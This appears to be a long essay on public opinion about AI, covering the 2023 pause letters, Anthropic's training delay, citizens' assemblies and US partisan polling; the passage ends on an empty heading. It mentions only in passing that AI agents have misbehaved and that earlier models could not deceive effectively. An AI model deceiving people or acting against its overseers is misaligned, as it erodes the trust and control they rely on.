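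The essay also says that the pause the 2023 letter called for "made little sense back then" because nobody could have used the extra time well. It argues that the models of that period were too weak to act independently or deceive anyone effectively, so using them to study dangerous AI was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

The executives had commercial interests in the rules they were proposing. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the appeal was just another attempt at "regulatory capture", or rules that suit established companies. Anthropic has since taken some steps alone. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company put off training its next model by at least six weeks,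 mainly to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, the match between a system's behaviour and its makers' intentions. Anthropic also promised to try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Both steps put the company at some disadvantage in a close race, but they are small.

The announcement, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), came less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. In it, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable" and instead set out principles for a law that would govern its speed.

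### Late for the products, early for the danger

Whether these warnings came in time depends on what they were meant to influence, but they were late relative to the technology's development. When the pause letter appeared, ChatGPT was probably the fastest-growing consumer product in history, and Microsoft had just committed billions of dollars to OpenAI. Scheufele, Brossard and Newman's essay on the "finite window" for public debate appeared the same year, also after mass use had begun.

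The letters came earlier when measured against regulation. The EU had proposed its AI Act in 2021 but had not passed it, and the United States had no comprehensive federal law on AI. Their writers were also trying to prevent disasters that had not happened. A warning can therefore come years before a danger but after investors and customers have made the technology hard to stop. Nanotechnology was in a similar position in 2004, but far fewer people had knowingly used it and far less money depended on it.

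### Too soon, too late or too narrow?

The publicity of 2023 worried some people who shared its aims. One argued that year that the efforts might have been "too successful too soon". If AI capable of causing extinction was more than ten years away, the public would hear about extinction, see mostly benefits and some ordinary harms, and by 2028 think the alarm had been silly. Leaders who had risked their reputations on it would be embarrassed and harder to persuade just as the danger became real. The proposed remedy was to admit openly that nobody knew when such AI would arrive, and to avoid needless quarrels with researchers on present harms, who might later appear to have been right.

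Others replied that AI would keep doing impressive things, so the concern would not look foolish even if the worst took decades. A third participant doubted this, because people who enjoy a technology and see no disaster tend to lose patience with its critics. So far events have favoured the view that the concern would not look foolish. In 2026 the heads of leading companies were giving more urgent warnings than in 2023, and they could point to actual misbehaviour by AI agents. But three years is too short to refute the original worry, which was about a world in which dangerous AI takes more than a decade to arrive.

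In the same period, other members of the field complained that it had been unprepared, and asked why nobody had written plans for persuading the wider world before interest surged. Some replied that the field had been tiny, with few good public communicators, and that for years voters had cared far more about the economy and health care. They also said that a plan written in advance would have become outdated as the policy proposals changed, and that some people had seen the surge coming and moved from technical work to outreach in 2022. One person who had spent years building public information websites was harsher, saying that the field's thinkers had little faith in public debate and sometimes discouraged those who wanted to try it.

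Others denied that there had been a failure, and they had a point if success meant getting attention. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, extinction risk had become a semi-respectable subject, newspapers were covering it sympathetically and the British government was paying for safety research. But the field did not need to consult the public to achieve any of this.

The argument in 2026 is about who belongs to the movement. In March a protest outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly white men, according to an article in Transformer. The article argues that by working in private, the field left a gap for industry lobbyists, populist politicians and radicalised individuals to fill. It recommends an alliance with people who are angry about jobs, surveillance, data centres or their children's use of chatbots. Insularity was also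 among the main complaints about the field in an earlier survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts. One of them, Daniel Filan, compared the field's situation to a world in which people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies.

The commentator Anton Leicht opposes a mass movement. Leicht thinks the field's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a coalition with a long list of grievances could waste both and drop existential risk from its agenda. Some campaigners for a pause want a broad movement but share part of Leicht's worry. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that climate change had become polarized in America and that "we need to avoid this outcome at all costs". The group therefore tries to appeal to both parties.

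Some people also fear violence. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about existential risk. The 2026 article suggests that such an attack was a foreseeable result of raising the alarm without first building a movement that could turn anger into politics. One case is weak evidence for that, and Leicht's side could as easily blame the alarm itself. Even so, opinion in the field has moved towards outreach. Leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley had long considered persuading the public a distraction. The institute now promotes a popular book on the danger, and two of its leaders met Senator Bernie Sanders in February.

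### Asking the public instead of warning it

Almost everything in this dispute concerns one-way communication. Thousands of people could sign the pause letter but had no organised discussion in which to question its authors. Two-way public engagement on AI has been separate and much smaller. Britain's Royal Society held public workshops on machine learning in 2016, when few people knew the term, but most such engagement came after ChatGPT. One of the largest exercises, which Meta helped to run, gathered 1,545 people to discuss generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, according to *Science and Technology*, a page from CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the university's Deliberative Democracy Lab.

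The fullest recent example comes from Snohomish County, north of Seattle. After reporters revealed that local officials in Washington state were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails and draft policy, the county council responded by supporting a civic assembly. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* says the organisers posted 15,000 invitations and delivered about 250 more by hand through social services. From those who replied, they chose a group that matched the population. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) says the assembly had 29 members, but New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* says it had 40. Each member received $500.

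The members met over three weekends in spring 2026. They questioned experts, acted out scenes such as an emergency call to an unhelpful machine, and pinned draft proposals to the walls for others to criticise. They also read a list of AI tools the county already used, including licence plate readers and a system that prompts emergency operators. One member asked, "Why are we here if they're already using this," and ended the question with an expletive. Although the exercise covered only one county's own purchases, it still came after many of the decisions had been made.

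Proposals needed 80% of the vote to pass, and 35 did. They included telling residents when AI helps to write an official email, leaving final decisions to humans, and setting up an oversight board with members from outside the government. A proposal to use AI as a tool for employees, not as a replacement for whole departments, won 79% of the 29 votes, one short of passing. One member who had hoped to stop the county using AI came to see its value for translation, while a software engineer gave more thought to its social effects. These are individual recollections, and people who volunteer for three weekends may be more open-minded than their neighbours. Still, these accounts suggest that people with strong views on AI can find common ground in the right setting.

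The council had promised beforehand to receive the proposals and reply to them, which was more than Britain's Nanojury was promised. *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI* (Richmond, 2026) describes how the council received the report, which assembly members presented on 8 July. Councillors said they would consider turning proposals into law, but they had not committed to adopting any. The assembly also did not have full control over its subject. Members who wanted to discuss the environmental impact of data centres had to write their recommendations in their own time, and the organisers agreed only later to print them as an appendix.

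Companies took part more directly in a November 2025 exercise on AI agents, which had Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash as collaborators. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes how 503 people in the United States and India read balanced briefings, questioned experts and talked in small groups on an online platform. Participants liked agents for low-risk tasks. They were wary of agents in medicine and finance, but were open to those uses if, for example, the agent had to ask for approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask about a user's cultural norms instead of guessing. Executives from Cohere and Meta welcomed the findings but did not pledge to change a particular product. *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, by the Collective Intelligence Project, a partner in the forum, acknowledges that "deployment is happening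 right now" and is settling many of the questions by default.

The month before, the same laboratory had run a deliberative poll on Colorado's AI law, which covers algorithms that make decisions about people in areas such as work and housing. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. This made the poll's design stronger than that of GM Nation?, whose small groups had no control group. But Colorado had passed the law in 2024, so the participants were discussing a decision legislators had already made.

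In 2025, 40 randomly selected residents of French-speaking Switzerland drew up 20 proposals. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, the proposals centred on privacy, transparency and meaningful human control.

None of these exercises was mainly about whether to slow or stop the most advanced AI, the question raised in the open letters. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of an event at Harvard, observes that there is little research on how people respond to that question in discussion. The question may still suit a citizens' assembly better than the technical details do. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) argues that assemblies are well placed to judge how much risk from AI a society should accept. In June 2026 a report from a project at Edinburgh called for a permanent British assembly on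 AI and society. Oliver Escobar, who designed the project's stakeholder assembly, says in the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* that AI has "outrun meaningful public input".

In his September essay, Amodei agrees that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", and says that one benefit of a slower pace is time for public deliberation. But his three steps are tasks for evaluators, companies and governments, and none is a way to consult the public.

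## Party differences in surveys about AI

The open letters of 2023 came out just as Americans were growing much more worried about AI. Pew Research Center has asked six times whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. The share of American adults who were more concerned than excited was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022, about two weeks after the release of ChatGPT. It had risen to 52% by early August 2023 and has hardly changed since, at 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026).

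Almost all of the rise happened in less than eight months. ChatGPT's spread, the pause letter and the statement on extinction all fell within that period, so the surveys cannot separate their effects. A change in the question's wording does not explain the rise. In 2021 Pew introduced the question with a short description of AI programs, which it later dropped, but the first survey without the description gave nearly the same result.

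### How the parties drew level

The national figure stayed flat after 2023 because Republicans and Democrats moved in opposite directions. Most of the party figures come from Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025), and they include independents who lean towards each party. The 2023 figure for Republicans is calculated from the nine-point fall Pew reports, and the 2021 figure is an estimate from the national total.

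| Pew survey | Republicans more concerned than excited | Democrats more concerned than excited | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | about 45% | 31% | Republicans higher by about 14 points |
| July–August 2023 | 59% | 46% | Republicans higher by 13 points |
| June 2025 | 50% | 51% | Democrats higher by 1 point |

Concern rose in every group between 2021 and 2023 (Tech Brew, 2025). Republicans then became less worried and Democrats slightly more worried. The national average obscured both changes, as the average did in Kahan's nanotechnology experiment.

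Donald Trump's return to the White House in January 2025 may have reassured some Republicans, but it cannot explain most of the rise in concern among Democrats, which had already grown by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, under a Democratic president.

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) breaks down answers by age but not by party, so the party series ends in 2025. The share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in June 2026, while the share among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 59% to 47%.

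### A 22-point gap and its margin of error

The parties are much further apart on newer questions. In late September 2026, the polling centre AP-NORC asked whether AI in the United States was developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said too quickly, a gap of 22 points.

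The margin of error for the whole sample was 2.9 points, but the margin for a gap between two parts of a sample is wider. A similar AP-NORC poll in April gives a guide to its size. In that poll, AP-NORC (2026) put the margin at 4.3 points for Republicans and 3.8 for Democrats. Adding the two together would exaggerate the uncertainty, because both samples are unlikely to be wrong by that much in opposite directions at once. Pollsters instead square each margin, add the squares and take the square root:

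√(4.3² + 3.8²) ≈ 5.7

The September sample was somewhat smaller, so 6 points is a fair estimate of the gap's margin of error, and the true gap was probably between 16 and 28 points. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) reports smaller margins for the June 2026 survey, 2.8 points for Republicans and 2.6 for Democrats, so a gap measured in that survey would have a margin of about 4 points.

A YouGov poll taken a few days before AP-NORC's found a gap of similar size. According to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. These figures count only the strongest answer, and many of the other Republicans may think the risks are fairly serious, so the two parties' majorities may disagree less than the figures suggest.

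### Different questions do not make a trend

Pew found a 1-point gap between the parties in June 2025, and AP-NORC found a 22-point gap fifteen months later. These results don't show that the parties diverged, because Pew asked how people feel about AI and AP-NORC asked about its speed. Someone who is equally excited and concerned may still want AI to slow down.

Surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania provide evidence that the gap between the parties depends more on the question asked than on when it is asked. The center surveyed about 1,300 adults in February and March 2026 and again in June and July, and most people took part both times. In the summer survey, according to the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI's impact on the country to be negative, a gap of 5 points. In the same survey,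 Democrats and Republicans were 22 points apart on whether the government had done too little to regulate AI.

National figures can mislead in the same way. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of Americans said AI was moving too fast in Pew's February 2026 survey. The figure was 71% in an Economist/YouGov poll in May (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026) and 64% in AP-NORC's poll in September. These figures probably differ because the pollsters used different samples and offered different answers. Pew, for example, let people say they were not sure. It is less likely that worry about the pace of AI fell over the summer, given that the heads of the leading companies had just called for a slowdown.

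### Where the parties agree and where they part

The table gives 2026 figures for several kinds of concern. The figures on pace come from AP-NORC, those on the seriousness of the risks from YouGov, and those on confidence from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). The rest come from Annenberg's summer survey.

| View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
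|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be bad for the country | 41% | 36% | 5 points |
| AI will be bad for privacy and data security | 74% | 65% | 9 points |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly | 65% | 53% | 12 points |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 74% | 61% | 13 points |
| AI will be bad for jobs | 66% | 50% | 16 points |
| AI will be bad for the environment | 58% | 37% | 21 points |
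| AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 points |
| The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 points |

Democrats worry more than Republicans on every item, but on most items at least half of Republicans are worried too. The parties also share some hopes. In Annenberg's spring survey, 57% of each party expected AI to be good for medical research.

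AP-NORC found that about eight in ten adults, with similar shares in both parties, wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 38% of all adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, while 25% were not concerned. Asked to choose, 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents doing harm by themselves.

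National totals limit how far apart the parties can be. Republicans, including leaners, make up a little under half of American adults. If all of the 25% who were unconcerned about survival were Republicans, they would be more than half of the party, so that total allows a wide split. The totals for Quinnipiac's question on safety standards allow a much smaller one. In that poll, 86% of adults wanted to require AI companies to meet independent standards, even if that slowed development, and only 9% were opposed. Even if every opponent were a Republican, most Republicans would not oppose the requirement.

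The share of Americans who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026, according to Pew. The parties differ more on whether they feel their own jobs are threatened. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans were worried that they would lose their job or some of their hours to AI (*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 2026). Both parties nevertheless counted protecting workers among their priorities in AP-NORC's poll.

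**Trust.** The clearest changes are in Pew's questions about confidence, which it asked in the same form in 2024 and in February 2026.

| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

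Republicans were more sceptical of the government than Democrats by 16 points in 2024, but by 2026 Democrats were more sceptical by 13 points. The presidency changed hands in between, and people tend to trust a government run by their own party, so the answers may have little to do with AI. Pew's March 2025 survey supports this reading. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to trust the United States to regulate AI (54% against 36%), but less likely to trust the European Union (33% against 54%).

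The change of president less easily explains the answers about companies. The parties were level on this question in 2024 and 12 points apart in 2026, although the national figure was 59% both times. The Axios Harris poll, which scores the reputations of well-known companies, shows a similar change for OpenAI, whose score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher two years later (Axios, 2026). These are points on a reputation score, not percentages of people, so the gap is not directly comparable to Pew's 12 points. The partisan gap for Anthropic was only 1 point, even though the company had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Either Republicans did not side with the president in that dispute, or few of them had heard of it.

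Majorities in both parties distrust AI companies on safety. In a November 2025 poll of likely voters for the campaign group Demand Progress, 78% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans did not trust the companies to put enough weight on it (*National AI Toplines*, 2025). In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% of all adults had little or no trust in the companies' leaders.

Majorities in both parties want more regulation of AI, though the gap between them is wide. This was already true before Trump's return. In a September 2024 YouGov poll cited by the campaign group Public Citizen, 83% of Kamala Harris's supporters and 66% of Trump's wanted more regulation of the AI industry.

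The Demand Progress poll suggests that views on regulating AI do not simply follow the usual party split over regulation. Respondents said what worried them more about the regulation of AI, and then about the regulation of business in general. On AI, 71% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans chose the same answer. On business in general, the parties chose opposite answers, by 65% to 27% among Democrats and 61% to 25% among Republicans. A group that campaigns on the issue paid for the poll, but the same people answered both questions, so a slanted sample would not easily produce this contrast.

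The order of the parties can even change with the wording of the question. A March 2026 poll reported by Napolitan News Service (2026) asked whether it was riskier to let companies develop AI with little regulation or to impose strict rules that might let China take the lead. Light regulation was the greater risk for 48% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats. The 6-point difference is within the margin of error for a poll of 1,000 voters, but Annenberg found a 22-point difference in the other direction. Mentioning China apparently did not push Republicans away from regulation, though one might have expected it to.

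### Data centres near home

Opinion on the data centres that run AI has moved faster than opinion on AI itself. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that the share of respondents who opposed building new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61% between its spring and summer surveys. Opposition rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans.

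Other polls found Republican opposition to data centers ranging from a third to just over half, but the gap between the parties stayed between about 15 and 20 points. In March, Gallup found 56% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans opposed, according to The Washington Times (2026). In April, Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) found about three-quarters of Democratic voters and just over half of Republican voters opposed. In a July poll for Politico, 53% of Harris voters and 33% of Trump voters opposed a site within three miles of their home, according to Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026).

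The polls differ on whether the gap between the parties is growing. Opposition rose faster among Democrats in the Politico poll, but slightly more among Republicans in the Annenberg poll. The margin of error on Annenberg's gaps is about 7 points, so its results are consistent with either trend.

Matt Levendusky, a political scientist who works on the Annenberg surveys, told WHYY that data centres are "almost the antithesis of a partisan issue" (*Opposition to data center construction is rising sharply, survey says*). He is right that people mostly agree on the subject, but he overstates the case, since 15 points is a real difference. In an August poll by Heatmap, opponents outnumbered supporters by 75 points among Democrats and by 43 among Republicans, according to TechRadar (2026).

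### Age and use often matter more than party

On several questions, young and old adults are further apart than Democrats and Republicans. In Annenberg's summer survey, 47% of adults under 30 and 30% of those 65 and over expected AI to be bad for the country. That gap is 17 points, compared with 5 between the parties. On harm to the environment, the age groups differed by 32 points and the parties by 21. These figures are rough because the age groups are small, with 213 and 289 people.

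People who use AI more also tend to view it more favorably. Among those who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to have a bad effect on the country, compared with 29% of those who had used it many times or almost daily. Annenberg found that this difference remained after controlling for party, age, education and other characteristics. This doesn't show that using AI improves people's opinion of it, because people who dislike AI may avoid it. Differences in use also can't explain the gap between the parties, since about a fifth of each party had not used AI in the past month.

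Similar shares of Republicans (73%) and Democrats (71%) had also read or heard at least some news of recent developments in AI, according to an August 2025 survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025).

Regulation is the exception, because party predicted opinions on it better than age or use did. The share of Annenberg's respondents who thought the government had done too little varied by only 10 points between age groups and by 8 between heavy users and non-users.

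Age differences also vary between surveys. The oldest Americans were the least pessimistic in Annenberg's survey but the most concerned in Pew's June 2026 survey, at 59%. Annenberg asked about the country's future, while Pew asked about AI in daily life, which may bother older people more.

### Is AI still a nonpartisan issue?

Several research teams have concluded that AI is not a party issue, or not yet. The communication scholar Dror Walter and colleagues asked a national sample the same questions about AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general, including whether they were credible, unbiased and prudent. People rated AI scientists lowest, mainly because they thought AI was having unintended consequences. But perceptions of AI were less polarized than perceptions of climate science or of science as a whole. Walter concluded in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived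 More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* that AI "has not been politicized in the U.S., at least not yet". The paper came out in June 2025, with its latest data from that year.

The University of Wisconsin group whose members wrote of a "finite window" for debate surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and reached a similar conclusion. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) call AI "a relatively nonpartisan issue". When asked how risky AI would be for society, 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans chose one of the top two answers on a five-point scale. For benefits, the figures were 27% and 29%. The widest difference was over federal funding for AI research, which 54% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans supported.

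In its spring survey, Annenberg asked whether Harris would have done a better or worse job than Trump on eight issues. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have done better. The 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. Levendusky called the relative lack of polarization "particularly striking".

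A 65-point gap is still very large, about three times the gap among the same people on whether the government should do more. When a question names two politicians, people mostly answer with their party. They did the same in an April poll that asked which party would handle AI better (Fox News, 2026). Among Republicans, 84% chose their own party, and voters as a whole preferred the Democrats by 51% to 46%. But many Americans have no party position on AI until a pollster asks them for one. When AP-NORC let people answer that neither party could be trusted to do a good job, 39% did, more than chose either party.

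John Gerzema, the head of the Harris Poll, disagrees with the academics. He told Axios in 2026 that "cultural fault lines are quickly being drawn" over AI. The Harris figures show a milder split than his words suggest, with 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats saying their opinion of AI had improved over the past year.

Later polls have made some of these conclusions out of date. Pew asked the same questions twice about trust in the government and in companies, and the parties' answers did change. The parties were still only 5 points apart on the country's general prospects with AI in the summer of 2026, so the Wisconsin conclusion holds. The September gaps of 22 and 24 points on the pace and seriousness of the danger are the hardest figures to interpret. All three September polls came out within weeks of the industry leaders' appeal for a slowdown, and Democrats may have responded to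 it more strongly than Republicans. But the gaps may equally have existed for a year or more, and only asking the same questions again would show which explanation is right.

Judging by surveys, the debate over AI does not yet seem to have hardened. Majorities of Democrats and Republicans take opposite sides on few questions, and the more worried party has changed since 2023. However, Democrats were more worried or distrustful than Republicans in nearly every 2026 poll, whichever firm conducted it. If that continues, Americans may come to see worry about AI as a Democratic view.

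### Climate change and other countries

The American party gaps on climate change (41 points) and fracking (45 points) are about twice as wide as the largest of these gaps on AI. The comparison is rough because the questions differ, but Walter and colleagues asked identical questions about AI scientists and climate scientists and also found more division over climate. The gap on AI could still widen, since the climate gap was once much narrower.

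Americans are more worried about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries where Pew has asked about it, according to *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026). Public First, a polling company that also surveys opinion abroad, calls strong opposition to data centres "a uniquely American phenomenon at the moment" in *The opposition to data centers* (2026). These comparisons are between whole countries, and a country with little concern overall could still have parties that disagree about AI. But they do show that the technology alone doesn't explain the American level of worry, since people elsewhere use it too.

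## How firmly people hold their opinions about AI

The 76% of Democrats who say in a poll that AI is developing too quickly include people who have worried about it for years and people who formed an opinion while answering the survey. An advertisement or a politician may easily change the minds of the second group but not the first, and the percentage does not distinguish between them.

Researchers can test how firmly people hold an opinion by interviewing the same people repeatedly, giving them new arguments, asking how certain they are, counting "don't know" answers, or rewording a question to see whether answers change. Salience, meaning how much an issue matters to people when they vote or rank problems, is a separate measure. Someone can hold an unshakeable view on a subject they rarely think about, as many absolute opponents of GM food seem to.

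### Unsure answers and unstable polls

Few pollsters ask people how certain they are about AI. One did ask about certainty on the narrower subject of data centres, in a January 2026 survey of 2,093 American adults for Politico. *What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026) reports that after a series of questions, 21% felt very confident in their answers and 44% somewhat confident. Roughly a quarter did not know what a data centre is or got its main purpose wrong. When asked about building one within three miles of their home, 37% were in favour, 28% were against and 36% were neither.

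Knowledge of AI itself was no better in a late 2024 survey of the United States, Germany and Italy. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, offered people money for correct answers, but only 24% picked the correct description of how chatbots such as ChatGPT work from three options, compared with about 33% expected from blind guessing.

Polls on local data centres have also given very different results. A Harvard and MIT poll in November 2025 found about 40% in favour and 32% opposed, according to Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* reports that four months later Gallup found 71% opposed, with 48% of all respondents strongly opposed. Gallup's party figures, 56% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans,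 almost certainly count only strong opponents, because they are too low to produce a total of 71%.

Part of the difference comes from the polls' answer options. About 28% of people in the first poll took neither side, while nearly everyone in Gallup's poll took one. But even if everyone in that 28% had been an opponent, opposition in the first poll would have reached only 60%. The rest of the difference must come from wording, sampling or a real change of opinion.

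Some of the change was probably real. In Politico's January poll, Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers about having a data centre near home. By July, according to the Washington Examiner, the same pollster found 53% of Kamala Harris's voters opposed, nearly double the share six months earlier. Many of these people may have been forming a first opinion rather than changing an old one.

Other surveys find more consistent opinions. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, who would regulate, and whether the rules were national or international. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first. This preference was much the same for AI in workplaces, policing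 and war, which is more consistent than improvised answers would be. Left-right ideology made no difference to these choices, though an average over seven countries could hide a gap between supporters of the American parties.

By contrast, a study by Sophie Borwein and colleagues found that opinions about AI are linked to party. They asked about 6,000 Americans and Canadians how AI would affect prices, product quality and jobs, and sorted them into four groups based on their answers. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, reports that the groups already line up with party preferences and predict which policies people want. Those who see AI as a threat favour slowing or stopping job losses, while optimists favour retraining. Borwein and colleagues surveyed people only once, as did Lundgren and Tallberg, so their results show that people's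 beliefs are consistent with one another but not that they last.

### Arguments that move people for a while

Battiston and colleagues ran the largest recent experiment on political messages about AI as part of their survey. Between 10 October and 4 November 2024, they randomly assigned 11,418 people to read one of three statements by an invented politician, or none. In the optimistic statement, the politician promised new jobs and support for AI. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer and worse jobs and promised to protect workers. In the balanced one, the politician called the future uncertain and promised both kinds of policy. Readers had to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing.

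Among people who read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation, and 45% were willing to sign a petition about it.

| Statement | Effect on wanting intervention | Effect on mentioning job losses as a reason | Effect on willingness to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −2.9 points | −3.0 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | +12.1 points | No significant effect |
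| Balanced | +4.0 points | +5.5 points | −3.5 points |

The statements' effects did not differ significantly by political ideology. The statements also tended to weaken people's existing views. The pessimistic statement raised worry about jobs mostly among optimists, and the optimistic one swayed only pessimists. This is nearly the opposite of the result of Kahan's nanotechnology experiment, in which balanced information made people with different values disagree more.

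When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they could no longer detect a difference among the four groups in demand for intervention. But the follow-up was small. If the participants were divided evenly among the groups, sampling error could hide a difference of up to about 5 points between any two groups, which is most of the original effect. Donald Trump's election win and the collapse of the German government in the meantime may also have affected the answers.

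Persuasion fades on most subjects, so its fading on AI does not prove that people hold their opinions about AI less firmly than their other opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political issues with a chatbot that tried to change their minds, and 36% to 42% of its effect remained after a month. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), about 14% of the chatbot's effect remained after five to ten months, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

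Warnings about extinction can shift a willing audience's opinions more. At the Harvard talk covered in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the audience's median estimated probability of an existential catastrophe if AI development continued unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%. People who already knew the subject well changed their views least, which is consistent with familiarity making opinions firmer. But the audience had chosen to attend a talk on AI risk, and half of them started at 50% or more.

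Campaigners doubt that such warnings work on everyone else. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that jobs, relationships and mental health rouse the public more than extinction does. But the two kinds of worry do not seem to compete. DIZH, a Zurich research initiative, summarises three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Dramatic warnings about the future did not reduce their concern about present harms. This weakens one complaint against the 2023 pause letter, that talk of distant dangers would distract people from biased algorithms.

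Pollsters have also included the counter-argument in the question. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 most American voters wanted stricter rules for AI even if China might take the lead as a result. More Republicans supported regulation on those terms than opposed it. A March 2025 survey found a similar result when it asked about American companies becoming less competitive. Most voters therefore still support regulation when the question includes its opponents' favourite argument, but nobody knows how many people the argument moved, because the poll did not ask a comparison group the question without it.

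Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), which tested arguments in conversation, found some conservative men worried that American rules would do nothing to restrain China. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement.

Polls that tell voters a favourable fact about data centres may overstate how much it changes their opinions, because asking people whether they have become more supportive right after they hear it invites them to say yes. After the Rainey Center, an advocacy group, told voters about water recycling, 33% said they had become more supportive and 13% less, with a net shift of 23 points among Republicans and 17 among Democrats. The Republican pollster Brent Buchanan got a less favourable response in focus groups, where participants could argue back. When told that data centres power satellite navigation and Netflix, some asked "Why do we need more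 data centers?", since those services already worked fine.

### Putting Trump's name in the question

The politician in Battiston and colleagues' experiment had no party, so the experiment tested arguments and not elite cues. The nearest thing to a test of cues is Politico's January poll. When Politico asked simply about building more data centres in the United States, 61% of Trump voters and 49% of Harris voters were in favour. When it described building them as part of a push by Trump to develop AI, support fell to 28% among Harris voters, and from 36% to 15% among voters undecided about the midterm elections.

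The 21-point drop is far larger than any effect the invented politician had, but it is hard to interpret because the second question added both AI and Trump. Barry Rabe, a public policy scholar at the University of Michigan, told Plautz and Marshall that both labels have negative associations but that Trump's name probably had the larger effect, since Democrats and undecided voters shifted most. A proper experiment would name Trump to one random group, a leading Democrat to a second and nobody to a third, with the question otherwise identical.

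Even that might overstate leaders' influence. *Real News, Weak Party Cues*, a summary of a 2025 study by Rasmus Skytte, reports that cues in real news coverage barely changed most people's views on policy, although artificial experiments commonly find strong effects. Real articles include other information alongside the leader's position. Many people also have no cue to follow yet. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked people to compare Harris and Trump, 24% answered "about the same" on AI regulation, a larger share than on any other issue.

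### One per cent of the vote

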